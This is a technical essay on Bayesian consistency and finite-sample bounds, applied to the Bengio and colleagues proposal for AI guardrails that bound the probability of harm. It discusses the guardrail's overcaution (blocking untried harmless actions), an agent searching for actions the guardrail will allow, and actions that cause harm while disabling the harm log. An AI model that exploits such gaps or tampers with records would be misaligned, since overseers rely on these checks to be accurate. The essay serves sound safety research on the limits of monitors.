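The KL condition does not guarantee consistency in this sense, because a large class can contain theories that happen to fit the noise. One example is the group of all theories that double the true probability of half of N slices and give the other half zero probability. After n observations in n different slices, about one in 2^n of these theories has doubled all n of those slices, and each of those theories makes the data 2^n times as probable as the truth does. The two factors cancel, so the group loses hardly any weight relative to the truth as long as N is much larger than n². If the prior puts enough weight on very large N, there are such groups however large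 n gets.

To prevent this, Barron and colleagues add a condition on the size of the class. At each n, it must be possible to split the class into a part with exponentially small prior weight and a part that fits under at most e^(cn) brackets, where c is small enough for the neighbourhood in question. A bracket is a curve that lies above every density in some group of theories and encloses an area barely greater than 1. One can then check brackets instead of individual theories. Each bracket far from the truth has an exponentially small chance of fitting the data nearly as well as the truth does, and these chances add up to very little even over e^(cn) brackets. The posterior weight of every Hellinger neighbourhood of the truth therefore goes to 1.

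| Result | Main conditions, besides i.i.d. data | Where the posterior ends up | Truths covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doob | Distinct theories | Any neighbourhood of the truth | All except a set with prior probability zero |
| Bengio and colleagues, Proposition 3.1 | Countable class of distinct theories | The true theory itself | Every theory with positive weight |
| Schwartz | Prior weight at every KL distance, and uniform tests | Neighbourhoods for which tests exist | Every truth that meets both conditions |
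| Barron and colleagues | Prior weight at every KL distance, and a limit on the size of the class | Any Hellinger neighbourhood | Every truth that meets both conditions |

Even when a posterior is Hellinger consistent, its estimate of a particular quantity can stay bad for a long time. If a situation arises once in a million observations, a theory can give every event a probability within one in a million of the true one and still be completely wrong about the risk in that situation.

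### Failures with priors that people have proposed

The weights e^(−4^m) are artificial. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, report that Bayesians objected similarly to Freedman's 1963 priors, saying "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." They answer this objection with a prior that a practising Bayesian had suggested for an ordinary problem.

Diaconis and Freedman prove that a Bayesian estimate of the centre of a set of measurements can fail to settle, however large the sample. Each measurement is the unknown centre plus a random error, and the learner knows that the errors are symmetric around zero but not the shape of their distribution. The prior on the centre is normal, and the prior on the shape is a symmetrised Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions that spreads its weight around a chosen base distribution. The base here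 is a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. For some smooth, symmetric error distributions, when the true centre is 0, the estimate is close to some number γ about half the time and close to −γ the other half, although the ordinary mean or median would find the centre.

This happens because a Dirichlet process produces only discrete distributions, which put all their probability on separate points. When no value repeats, the learner gets almost no information about the shape from the data. In the cases that fail, it estimates the centre essentially as if the errors were exactly Cauchy. The penalty for a candidate centre θ on a measurement x is then ln(1 + (x − θ)²) nats. Suppose the errors are +2 or −2 with equal probability. (The proof smooths these two points into a density with three peaks, the highest at zero.) The true centre, 0, has a penalty of ln 5, or 1.609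 nats, per measurement. A centre at 1.73 or −1.73 has an average penalty of only 1.386 nats, because it is close to half of the data and the Cauchy's heavy tails limit the penalty for the other half. After 100 measurements with equal numbers of each error, each wrong centre is favoured over the true one by about 5 billion to 1. Chance imbalances in the data determine which of the two wrong centres is favoured more.

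A normal base distribution would have avoided the problem, because its losses grow with squared distance, and the average squared distance is smallest at the true centre. The choice of base distribution looks like a technicality, and many users would make it for convenience.

In a second example, a learner tests whether data follow a specific continuous distribution H. It seems natural to give half the prior weight to H and half to a Dirichlet process centred on H. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that mixing a Dirichlet prior with a single point can destroy consistency. The inconsistency again comes from discreteness. With a standard concentration of 1, the probability that n draws from the process are all different is 1/n!. Data from any continuous distribution are all different, so ten observations multiply the odds on H by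 about 3.6 million, whether or not they resemble H. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) discusses this prior and argues against the assumption that inconsistency arises only in contrived or pathological cases.

### How common are the failures?

According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, critics also objected that constructing the bad prior in Freedman's first example requires knowing the truth, so the example might show only that bad luck is possible. Freedman answered in 1965 with a theorem about all pairs of a truth and a prior, for observations with infinitely many possible values. It shows that the consistent pairs form a set "of the first category", which topologists consider negligible, so in that sense most pairs are inconsistent.

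This is compatible with Doob's theorem that every prior is consistent for almost all truths, because the two results measure size differently. For example, if we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and surround the k-th one with an interval of length ε/2^k, the intervals have a total length of at most ε, yet they come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1. The numbers that stay covered however small ε becomes have a total length of zero, but a topologist counts them as nearly all the numbers between 0 and 1. The philosophical paper *Bayesian Orgulity* describes a property as typical if the set of things that have it is overwhelmingly large "in some appropriate sense", so anyone who calls a property typical has to specify that sense.

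We can't infer from either sense how often a statistician who chooses a prior carefully will get an inconsistent posterior. But Freedman's theorem does show that a posterior can be inconsistent even when the prior excludes nothing. Larry Wasserman, a co-author of the 1999 paper on Hellinger consistency, wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013) that the theorem still lacked an adequate answer.

The problem remains even if we consider only truths that a computer can calculate. *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) shows that a version of Freedman's result holds in computable probability theory, so some computable truths are not "computably consistent". A prior over programs does avoid the original problem, because it gives each computable theory a positive weight, and the countable argument then applies if the data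 are i.i.d.

### What a sensible prior would have to satisfy

Good evidence supports the reply that sensible priors avoid these failures. Freedman himself constructed tail-free priors, which are consistent at every truth when the observations are whole numbers. Diaconis and Freedman add that such priors can approximate any other prior, so a learner can keep most of its prior and change only the details that cause inconsistency. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) re-examines Andrew Barron's 1988 counterexample, in which the prior meets the KL condition but the posterior is not Hellinger consistent. The counterexample remains the only known one of its kind, and the paper finds that it depends on "an unnatural link" between the prior, the model and the truth.

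It can be hard to tell by inspection which priors are sensible. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, study a learner who predicts a number from a long list of yes-or-no facts. The prior is a mixture whose k-th component uses only the first k facts. If each component is a standard normal distribution, the estimates are consistent for every possible relationship between the facts and the number. If the components are flat, which many people would consider more neutral, the estimates are usually inconsistent.

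Relying on the reply therefore requires a proof about the specific prior. For a countable class, it is enough to show that the prior gives the true theory positive weight. For an uncountable class, the usual approach is to show that the prior puts positive weight within every positive KL distance of each possible truth, and then to bound the size of the class if decisions need Hellinger closeness. Both approaches require assumptions about where the truth might lie.

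### Do the theorems cover neural networks?

In one sense, consistency theorems do apply to neural networks. A network with a fixed design stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many possible settings. If we treat settings that yield the same distribution as one theory, the class of theories is finite and Proposition 3.1 applies to the exact posterior, provided that the data are i.i.d. and some setting matches the truth exactly. Idealised networks with continuous weights require results like Schwartz's. *Bayesian Deep Generative Models for Multiplex Networks with Multiscale Overlapping Clusters* (2024) uses both Doob's and Schwartz's theorems to prove consistency for a deep model of connections between nodes. The proof also needs constraints on the parameter space, because the predicted distribution can converge without the parameters converging. The result covers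 only that statistical model, which is far from a world model trained on text. A finite class also doesn't remove the practical worry behind the counterexamples. Diaconis and Freedman expected the oscillation they found in the limit to appear in large finite samples too when a problem has many dimensions.

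## Why a limit does not settle a given dataset

Even when a consistency theorem covers the model class, the argument for trust still needs premise 2, that the posterior is near the truth at the n actually available. Consider a procedure for the coin that reports a 25% probability of harm until the 10^12th toss, whatever the earlier tosses show, and from then on reports the exact posterior prediction from all the tosses. This procedure is consistent because its later answers are those of a consistent posterior. But if the coin is fair, a guardrail that uses it with a threshold of 0.3 allows every toss before the 10^12th, at a true risk of 0.5. At one toss a second, that period lasts about 32,000 years. So consistency alone puts no limit on the error after ten tosses or a billion.

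A prior can produce the same delay even though Bayes' rule reweights the theories from the first toss. When the coin is fair, the log odds move towards the fair theory by an average of 0.144 nats per toss. A learner who gives the fair theory a prior weight of about 2^(−208 billion) will therefore keep treating the coin as biased for around 10^12 tosses. Proposition 3.1 still applies to this learner because the weight is positive, so rejecting such a prior requires a reason other than consistency.

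Philosophers have met this problem in debates about induction. Charles Sanders Peirce justified induction by its long-run behaviour, and *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) quotes him as saying that the method "must in the long run produce a convergence (though irregular) to the truth". Hans Reichenbach gave a similar defence of the "straight rule", which takes the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the long-run frequency. The central difficulty, as Cory Juhl describes it, is that too many other rules also converge whenever the straight rule does. Juhl therefore asks that a method also reach the truth as quickly as possible, and proves that the straight rule does so while uncountably many convergent methods do not. However, a method that cannot be made faster may still be slow. Exact Bayesian updating needs about 23,000 tosses to favour a 51% coin over a fair one by 99 to 1.

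Requiring convergence can still be useful. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends judging priors by the posteriors they lead to, and cites an argument that uses convergence to support a disputed axiom of probability. A prior is defective if it would leave a learner wrong forever, but a learner whose prior passes this test may still be wrong now.

### A bound with an unknown starting point

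Proposition 3.3 in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues is the asymptotic harm bound described earlier. If τ̃ is the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, there is some N such that, for every n ≥ N,

P(harm | x, τ*, data) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, data),

where x is the context, such as a situation and a proposed action. N, the point from which τ* stays the most probable theory, depends on which theory is true and on the observations that happen to arrive, and nothing in the data announces that n has passed it.

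The coin example shows that the bound can fail before N. The biased theory predicts half as much harm as the fair one, so its product is larger only when the odds on bias exceed 2. Seven heads in ten tosses give odds of 2.14, which makes the biased theory τ̃ and sets the supposed upper bound at 0.25, but if the coin is fair, the true risk is 0.5. A fair coin gives seven or more heads in 17% of runs of ten, so the bound fails that often at ten tosses, and about 0.3% of the time at a hundred.

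After seven heads, the ordinary posterior prediction is 0.330. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.3 would therefore block the toss if it used this average, but allow it if it used the theory that Bengio and colleagues call cautious. That theory is guaranteed to be cautious only after N.

These failure rates are easy to calculate because there are only two theories and we know both. For the general case, Bengio and colleagues state that they do not address the rate of convergence, and that guarantees about it need specific assumptions about the prior and the set of theories.

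### How the prior sets the waiting time

For a single rival, the wait is easy to estimate, because the log-odds of the truth rise on average by the KL divergence with each observation. If the truth starts behind, the two theories reach parity after about

n ≈ ln(prior weight of the rival / prior weight of the truth) / KL divergence.

Suppose the truth starts 1,000 bits (693 nats) behind, about as far as in the factory example, but gains only 0.001 nats per observation. Parity then takes about 693,000 observations. Another 4,600 are enough to bring the odds from even to 99 to 1, so the prior accounts for almost the entire wait. (For two similar coins with this divergence, chance shifts the date of parity by about 37,000 tosses either way.)

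Neither number is extreme. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, or a line or two of code. Under a prior that favours short programs, a true theory that needs one extra clause could easily start that far behind. A divergence of 0.001 nats is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52.2% of the time. It could also come from two theories that agree on 999 of every 1,000 observations and differ by an average of one nat on the other.

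| Truth starts behind by | Gains 0.1 nats per observation | Gains 0.001 nats | Gains 0.000001 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 69 | 6,900 | 6.9 million |
| 1,000 bits | 6,900 | 693,000 | 693 million |
| 1,000,000 bits | 6.9 million | 693 million | 693 billion |

An operator can't tell which cell of this table applies, because both the head start and the divergence depend on which theory is true. Planning for the worst case doesn't help either if the class of theories is infinite. The prior weights add up to 1, so they must get arbitrarily close to zero, and rival theories may be arbitrarily hard to tell apart.

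This worry is less serious for average prediction. A rival that loses only 0.001 nats per observation predicts almost as well as the truth, and bounds on cumulative error confirm that relying on it for a while adds little prediction error overall. But the two theories may differ mainly about the few cases in which someone gets hurt.

### When the harm is rare

Suppose each use of a product causes an accident with probability 10^(−6), while a rival theory holds that accidents never happen. The two theories agree about everything else. Each clean trial then multiplies the odds on the rival by 1/(1 − 10^(−6)). After 100,000 clean trials, those odds have grown by a factor of only

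(1 − 10^(−6))^(−100,000) ≈ e^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

A run this clean is also likely, with a probability of 90%. A learner who started with even odds now puts the risk at 4.75 × 10^(−7), about half its true value. One who started at 99 to 1 in favour of the rival puts it at 9.1 × 10^(−9), 110 times too low. If people then use the product ten million times a year, this second learner expects one accident every eleven years, while the true rate is about ten a year.

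The waiting-time formula fails here. A single accident would rule out the rival, so the KL divergence is infinite and the formula gives a wait of zero. But the divergence is an average, and it is infinite only because of an event that will probably not appear in the dataset. The actual wait is the time until the first accident, which averages a million trials and has a 5% chance of exceeding three million.

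Perhaps no sensible learner would consider just two accident rates. Let us give the learner a prior over all rates r between 0 and 1, with density proportional to r^(a−1). A smaller a puts more weight near zero. After 100,000 clean trials, the estimated risk is a/(100,001 + a):

| Value of a | Estimated risk after 100,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |

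The three learners have the same data, but their estimates span a factor of 100. The middle estimate is right only because that learner's prior happened to suit the true rate. The data rule out high rates, and a test-sample bound could put the risk below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence without using a prior. But the data can't distinguish among the lower rates.

A stronger reply is that a world model can predict a danger without data on past accidents. For example, a system that has learned enough chemistry from ordinary reactions can predict that the two industrial wastes will give off a toxic gas when mixed, even if nobody has ever mixed them. Many theories that predict no gas also get common reactions wrong, so data on common reactions is evidence against those theories. People judge many unprecedented risks this way, and it gives a broad world model a real advantage over a tally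 of accidents.

The advantage depends on the data containing many cases where the rival theories make different predictions. A theory that combines ordinary chemistry with a special exception for this one mixture fits the same data perfectly. As with the program that switches to tails after ten tosses, only the prior counts against it, so we rely on the prior to penalise the exception by the right amount.

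### Harm that occurred and harm that someone recorded

In the accident case, enough trials would eventually settle the matter, but Section 4 of the 2024 paper describes two theories that data may never separate. The harm variable equals 1 under the true theory, τ*, when harm has occurred, and under the other, τ†, when harm has been recorded as having occurred. The two theories otherwise make the same predictions about observations.

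While the recording process works, every observation is equally probable under both theories, so each likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Bengio and colleagues accept that we should not expect τ* to win out, even if nobody ever makes a mistake in recording harm. If the process does fail, the odds shift toward τ†, because the data come from the log and τ† predicts the log better. Suppose a hospital injures a patient and its log shows no injury. If τ* gave that entry a probability of 1% and τ† gave it 99%, the entry multiplies the odds against τ* by 99.

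This matters most for an action that would injure someone and also disable the log. Under τ* the probability of harm is close to 1, and under τ† it is close to 0. With even prior odds, the estimate is about 0.5, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.3 blocks the action. With prior odds of 99 to 1 in favour of τ†, the estimate is 0.01, so the guardrail allows it. Both estimates would stay the same after a million correct log entries.

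Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which a guardrail takes the highest estimate from all theories with enough posterior weight instead of averaging. If the cut-off is low enough, τ* and τ† will very probably both stay above it for as long as recording has not failed. The system could then avoid the first instance of tampering, provided that τ* counts tampering with the record as a harm. The remedy needs a prior that gives τ* reasonable weight and a log that has not already failed for an innocent reason, such as a clerical error.

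An independent audit would catch many faults in the log, which is a good reason to have one, but it would not necessarily separate the theories. The audit produces a second record, and a theory that defines harm as "recorded in the log or found by the audit" would fit every case in which the two records together are correct.

### What contraction rates add

Statisticians have results that go further than consistency, because they describe how fast the posterior closes in on the truth. Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart (2000), in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, study the contraction rate, a sequence ε_n that shrinks to zero. If the posterior contracts at this rate, then for a sufficiently large constant M,

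P_n(theories at a distance of at least Mε_n from τ*) → 0.

Their main theorem has two essential conditions, which put numbers on the requirements in Schwartz's theorem:

- The class must not be too big. It can contain at most e^(nε_n²) theories that all lie at least ε_n apart.

- The prior must put enough weight near the truth, at least e^(−Cnε_n²) on theories whose KL divergence from the truth is at most ε_n². (They must also satisfy a similar limit on the average squared log-likelihood ratio.)

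The second condition gives the same waiting time as the earlier example. If the prior weight near the truth is 2^(−1000) and C is 1, then ε_n² can't be smaller than 693/n. At 693,000 observations this bound is 0.001, the divergence in that example. Ghosal and colleagues conclude, as a rough rule, that a prior should spread its weight evenly for the posterior to attain the best possible rate. They add that no truly uniform prior exists for an infinite-dimensional model.

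*Convergence rates of posterior distributions for noniid observations* (Ghosal and van der Vaart, 2007) extends these results to data that are not independent and identically distributed, including some time series. This removes one of the objections to Proposition 3.1, but the guarantee is still a limit. So the procedure that waits for 10^12 tosses before copying the posterior has the same contraction rate as the posterior itself.

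Rates also depend heavily on the number of inputs. For a function of d inputs with smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has, the standard rate is n^(−s/(2s+d)), where n is the number of observations. With smoothness 1 and ten inputs, the rate is n^(−1/12), so reducing the error to 0.1 requires 10^12 observations, ignoring constants.

A rough calculation shows where that number comes from. Dividing each input's range into ten parts makes 10^10 cells. A function with a slope of about 1 changes by roughly 0.1 across a cell, so the learner needs a separate estimate for each one. If each observation has random noise of size 1, averaging 100 of them reduces the error to 0.1. A hundred observations in each of 10^10 cells is 10^12 in total.

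| Inputs | Smoothness | Rate | Observations for an error of 0.1, constants ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | n^(−1/4) | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 | n^(−1/12) | 10^12 |
| 10 | 5 | n^(−1/4) | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 | n^(−1/102) | 10^102 |

The constants matter a great deal when the rate is slow. Suppose the error is M × n^(−1/12). Reaching an error of 0.1 takes 244 million observations if M is 0.5, and 4 × 10^15 if M is 2. The theorem requires only that M be sufficiently large. It also doesn't specify how much posterior weight remains outside the neighbourhood at a given n.

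For simple models, statisticians can estimate how much uncertainty remains after a finite number of observations. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the posterior for p after n tosses has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n) once n is fairly large. For a fair coin, that is 0.05 after a hundred tosses. But this estimate relies on knowing that the data are tosses of a single coin.

### Can low-dimensional structure rescue the rate?

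Real problems may be much easier than the worst case. If harm depends on only two of the ten inputs, for example, 10,000 observations could be enough instead of 10^12. The learner need not know in advance which two, because some priors achieve the faster rate when this structure is present and the slower one when it isn't. Van der Vaart's *Some Frequentist Results on Posterior Distributions on Infinite-dimensional Parameter Spaces* covers this property, called adaptation, for Gaussian process priors, which are priors over functions. Neural networks provide practical evidence that real problems are easier, since they predict images and text, which have thousands of dimensions, far better than the worst-case rates would allow.

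Finite data may not show whether the structure holds everywhere. Suppose harm depends on two inputs except in one of the 10^10 cells, where its probability climbs steeply to 0.5. A million observations scattered at random have a 99.99% chance of missing that cell. If they do, the data will look the same as if the simple structure held everywhere. A bound on how steeply the probability of harm can rise would rule out such a cell, but that bound would also need to be justified.

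Fresh test data can check whether the system's average error is small. This check works whether or not the structure assumed by the rate theorem is present, so the support comes from the test and not from the theorem. A single cell with a large error, however, adds almost nothing to the average. That cell would matter little if situations arose at random, but an agent that searches for profitable actions the guardrail will allow might end up there often.

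### Do priors wash out?

Most of these difficulties come from the prior. Bayesians traditionally answer worries about priors by arguing that, as *Essays on Learning and Induction* describes, differences between priors "wash out" as shared information accumulates. The main theorem behind this claim is a 1962 result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on the merging of opinions.

The theorem concerns two learners who watch the same sequence of observations. At each stage, we measure their disagreement by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event in the entire future sequence. If the learners' priors are mutually absolutely continuous, each is certain that this distance will go to zero. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain the condition as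 agreement on which events are possible, meaning that neither learner gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible.

The condition is more demanding than it sounds because it also covers events about infinite sequences. The QuantEcon lecture *Merging of Opinions* describes two learners, one certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other certain that it does so 75% of the time. Both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability, but each rules out the other's long-run frequency, so the distance between their beliefs stays at 1 forever.

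Agreement with the truth needs a similar condition. A learner with a smooth prior over the coin's bias gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. If that is the true bias, the learner's forecast for the next toss still converges to 0.65, but the distance between its forecast for the entire future and the true distribution remains 1. A countable list of theories avoids this problem. Two learners who give positive weight to every theory on the list meet the condition, and both merge with the truth if it is on the list.

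In one of QuantEcon's simulations, a sceptic starts with an 11% forecast of heads and an optimist with 89%, and the coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart, but the total variation distance is still 0.23. For this pair of priors, the distance falls roughly as 5.85/√n, so reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses. That estimate comes from the particular priors and the coin model, because the theorem gives no formula for how fast the distance falls.

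Disagreement can even grow before it shrinks. QuantEcon constructs an example with five possible outcomes in which the first observation raises the expected distance from 0.200 to 0.233, and the second brings it to zero.

Merging is slowest for rare events. In another simulation, QuantEcon draws 80 coins from the sceptic's prior. After 2,000 tosses the average distance is still 0.299, and the five slowest cases all have a true probability of heads below 0.4%, a range where the optimist's prior puts very little weight. If no heads have appeared in 2,000 tosses, the sceptic gives the next toss a 0.05% chance of heads and the optimist gives it 0.40%. If heads stood for an accident, their estimates of the risk would differ by a factor of eight.

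The same thing happens with the one-in-a-million accident. The learner who began at even odds and the one who began at 99 to 1 each give positive weight to both theories, so the theorem applies to them. After 100,000 trials without an accident, their estimates of the risk still differ by a factor of 52.

Merging also covers only events that the learners can observe. Suppose a log of harms has never failed, and two learners give different weights to "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded". They forecast the log's entries identically as long as it keeps working. But after any number of entries, they can still disagree about the harm from an action that would disable the log.

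## Bayesian bounds that hold at every sample size

Some Bayesian guarantees hold at every sample size, not just asymptotically. If the model class is countable and the true theory τ* has a positive prior weight w, there are such bounds on the exact posterior in which w is the only unknown quantity. These bounds don't require the observations to be independent.

### A fixed budget for prediction errors

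Suppose a learner predicts each observation from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability that the learner assigned in advance to the whole sequence. Call it m. It equals the average of the theories' likelihoods, weighted by the prior:

m(data) = Σ P(τ) τ(data).

One term of this sum is w × τ*(data), and no term is negative, so m(data) is at least w × τ*(data). Taking logarithms gives

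ln(τ*(data) / m(data)) ≤ ln(1/w).

The left side is the log-likelihood of the data under the truth minus their log-likelihood under the learner. It sums one term per observation, and each term's expected value is the expected KL divergence of the truth's predictive distribution from the learner's. The total expected KL error over the first n predictions is therefore at most ln(1/w) for every n.

For the coin with two equally likely boxes, the budget is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the coin is biased, the learner uses an average of about 0.27 nats in the first ten tosses. A learner who starts with odds of 99 to 1 against bias has a budget of 4.6 nats.

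Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of universal prediction, proved a bound of this kind in 1978 for a prior over all computer programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the result for a deterministic world: the total error is at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the observations. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, derives the general form for any countable class. More recently, Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, use it to explain how a language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. A model trained well enough on many tasks behaves like m, so its total error on any one task is limited by that task's prior weight. (This holds for the exact average. Li and Teng prove a weaker bound for networks that only approximate it.)

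Under a prior of 2^(−L), the bound ln(1/w) for a true theory 1,000 bits long is 693 nats. Hutter also shows that the expected number of times the learner's probability for a given outcome differs from the true probability by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². For this theory and an ε of 0.1, that limit is about 69,000. Over a million predictions, at least 93% should therefore be within 0.1 of the true probability on average.

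This bound is consistent with the slow contraction rates for functions of many inputs. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the bound through w, which is small when the truth is complicated. If a function of ten inputs needs a separate three-bit value in each of 10^10 cells, the true theory is about 3 × 10^10 bits long, and its budget is about 20 billion nats.

### Fifty large errors at unknown times

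Suppose the learner gives a probability of 10^(−6) to a harm that is certain to happen. The log loss from this error is ln(10^6), or 13.8 nats, so a bound of 693 nats allows about 50 such errors. Each error multiplies the true theory's posterior weight by a million, so 50 of them raise it from 2^(−1000) to about 0.09. Another such error would then raise the weight above 1, which is impossible.

The budget does not limit when these errors occur. Suppose a chemical plant has 50 faulty valves, each of which will burst the first time someone opens it. The faults are unrelated, and each takes 20 bits to describe, so the true theory is 1,000 bits longer than one in which all the valves are sound. Before a faulty valve is opened, the learner puts the probability that it will burst at about 2^(−20), or one in a million. The learner will make all 50 errors, and if the operators keep those valves shut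 for ten years, the errors will come after ten years of nearly perfect predictions.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states more generally that the number of errors in a deterministic world is of the order of the world's complexity. The 2011 treatise adds that the learner's doubt about the next observation is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps t. This convergence is fast by most standards, but the 50 valve openings can all be among the exceptional steps.

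The bound also covers only predictions about observations the learner later receives, so it excludes unrecorded harms and the risks of actions nobody takes. Hutter's extension of the result from predictions to decisions assumes that actions do not influence the environment. Under that assumption, if perfect knowledge would have avoided all losses, the learner's total loss is at most 2 ln(1/w), where the worst loss from a single decision counts as 1. For the 1,000-bit theory, that is about 1,386. An advertiser might accept 1,386 wasted ad placements over all time, but a bound that allows 1,386 catastrophes is useless.

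We can restart the calculation at any time, using the learner's current posterior as the prior. After n observations, the remaining budget is ln(1/P_n(τ*)), and the learner's probability for a harm that is certain to occur is at least P_n(τ*). The valve example is dangerous because the truth has very small posterior weight. To limit the error on a particular action, we therefore need a lower bound on that weight.

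### Why the truth rarely loses much weight

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues supplies such a limit. The proof follows the inverse of the truth's posterior weight,

W_n = 1/P_n(τ*).

If the coin is biased and both boxes are equally likely, W starts at 2. A head raises the biased theory's weight to 0.6, which brings W down to 1.67. A tail lowers the weight to one third, which takes W up to 3. Since heads come up three quarters of the time, the expected value after one toss is

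0.75 × 1.67 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.

So W does not change on average. In general, each observation x multiplies W by m(x)/τ*(x), the learner's probability for x divided by the true probability. Since x is drawn from the true distribution, we average this ratio by multiplying it by τ*(x) and summing over x. The τ*(x) cancels, leaving a sum of the learner's probabilities, which is at most 1. W is therefore a supermartingale, a process that never increases on average (Lemma 4.1 of the paper). The proof doesn't need independent observations because it works at each step given everything seen so far.

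Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if a non-negative supermartingale starts at W_0, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most W_0/λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. Suppose the price never rises on average, and an investor buys at W_0 and plans to sell at ten times that price. If the sale happened more than 10% of the time, the investor would profit on average, which is impossible.

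Here W_0 is 1/w. Setting λ to 1/(δw) gives Proposition 4.2: with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior weight never falls below δw. For example, if the truth's prior weight is 0.01, its posterior weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.0005.

Because this limit applies to the whole sequence, a single δ also covers an operator who consults the guardrail after every toss.

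### The most cautious theory in the set

Proposition 4.4 concerns a set of theories that is likely to contain the truth. With the theories ranked by posterior weight, the set includes each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. That combined weight is never more than 1, so the set includes every theory with a weight of at least α. If α is below δw, then by Proposition 4.2 the truth stays in the set at every n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

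Proposition 4.5 follows. The guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts, so it is at least as high as the true probability whenever the set contains the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability for every action at every sample size.

This guarantee is much better suited to rare harms than the cumulative one. If the learner starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the theory that accidents never happen, and the true rate is one in a million, its posterior prediction is 110 times too low after 100,000 clean trials. With δ at 0.05 and α just under 0.0005, the true theory is still in the set because its weight is 0.009, well above α, so the cautious estimate is exactly one in a million. The true theory would drop out only after about three million clean trials, and the chance of such a run is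 5%, almost exactly δ.

The coin example shows the drawback of the extra safety. Suppose δ is 0.1, α is 0.049, and the guardrail blocks the toss if the highest estimate in the set is above 0.3. The guardrail then blocks until the fair theory's weight drops below 0.049.

| Guardrail, checked after every toss | Chance of ever allowing a fair coin | Tosses before the average log odds are high enough to allow a biased coin |
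|---|---|---|
| Posterior prediction | 17% to 25% | 11 |
| Most cautious theory in the set | 3% to 5% (guaranteed to be at most 10%) | 23 |

After the ten tosses in the original table, the fair theory still has a weight of 0.135, so the cautious guardrail blocks the toss that the other guardrail allows.

The draft post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, which is otherwise critical, calls the result "a non-trivial theorem". The result has the form of a certificate for a guardrail that computes the exact posterior, provided the guardrail's owner openly assumes that the truth is in the class with a weight above α/δ. The remaining question is whether an α small enough to satisfy this assumption is practical.

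### The price of a small prior weight

For a true theory with a prior weight of 2^(−100) and a δ of 0.01, α must be below about 8 × 10^(−33). A set with so low an entry requirement can be enormous. Bengio and colleagues prove that it is always finite, and their argument also yields a maximum size. If the leading theory has half the posterior weight, the set can contain about 0.693/α theories:

| Prior weight of the truth | α must be below (for δ = 0.01) | Maximum size of the set |
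|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 9.8 × 10^(−6) | 71,000 |
| 2^(−100) | 7.9 × 10^(−33) | 9 × 10^31 |
| 2^(−1000) | 9.3 × 10^(−304) | 7 × 10^302 |

The actual set may be far smaller, but someone has to find its most pessimistic member. Random sampling from the posterior won't work, because a theory with a weight of 10^(−32) turns up about once in 10^32 draws. Bengio and colleagues accept that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest training a network to propose pessimistic theories. This could work well in practice, but the guarantee no longer applies if the network misses the most pessimistic one.

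Even a perfect search may produce a useless guardrail. For any untried action, some theory matches the leading theory on all the data so far but predicts that the action causes a disaster. If the extra clause takes 60 bits, then under a prior that favours short programs this theory has about 10^(−18) of the leading theory's weight. That is still about 10^14 times α, so the theory is in the set and the estimated harm is close to 1. The guardrail therefore blocks the action, which prevents the trial that would refute the theory. The same happens with any untried action that a program can single out in about 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of text.

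Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, noting that some simple theories might predict harm from harmless actions however large the dataset. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. Each demonstration can weaken or eliminate the theories that predicted harm from that action, so demonstrations should help with routine work. They help less with new actions, for which people would most want a world model's predictions.

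An operator could choose a larger α, but the guarantee would then cover fewer possible truths. With an α of 10^(−6) and a δ of 0.01, it covers only theories with a prior weight above 10^(−4), which means programs of at most 13 bits. A larger α also conflicts with the need for a large model class. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the results as "assuming a sufficiently broad prior". A broader prior is more likely to include the truth, but it spreads its weight over more theories, which tends to lower w and so α.

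Improving the proof of Proposition 4.2 alone would not allow a larger α, because the proposition is tight. The paper shows this with an example of two theories that disagree only about the first observation. If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.01 in that example, then 10% of the time its weight falls to about 0.001 and stays there. A larger α would need extra assumptions about the theories or the data.

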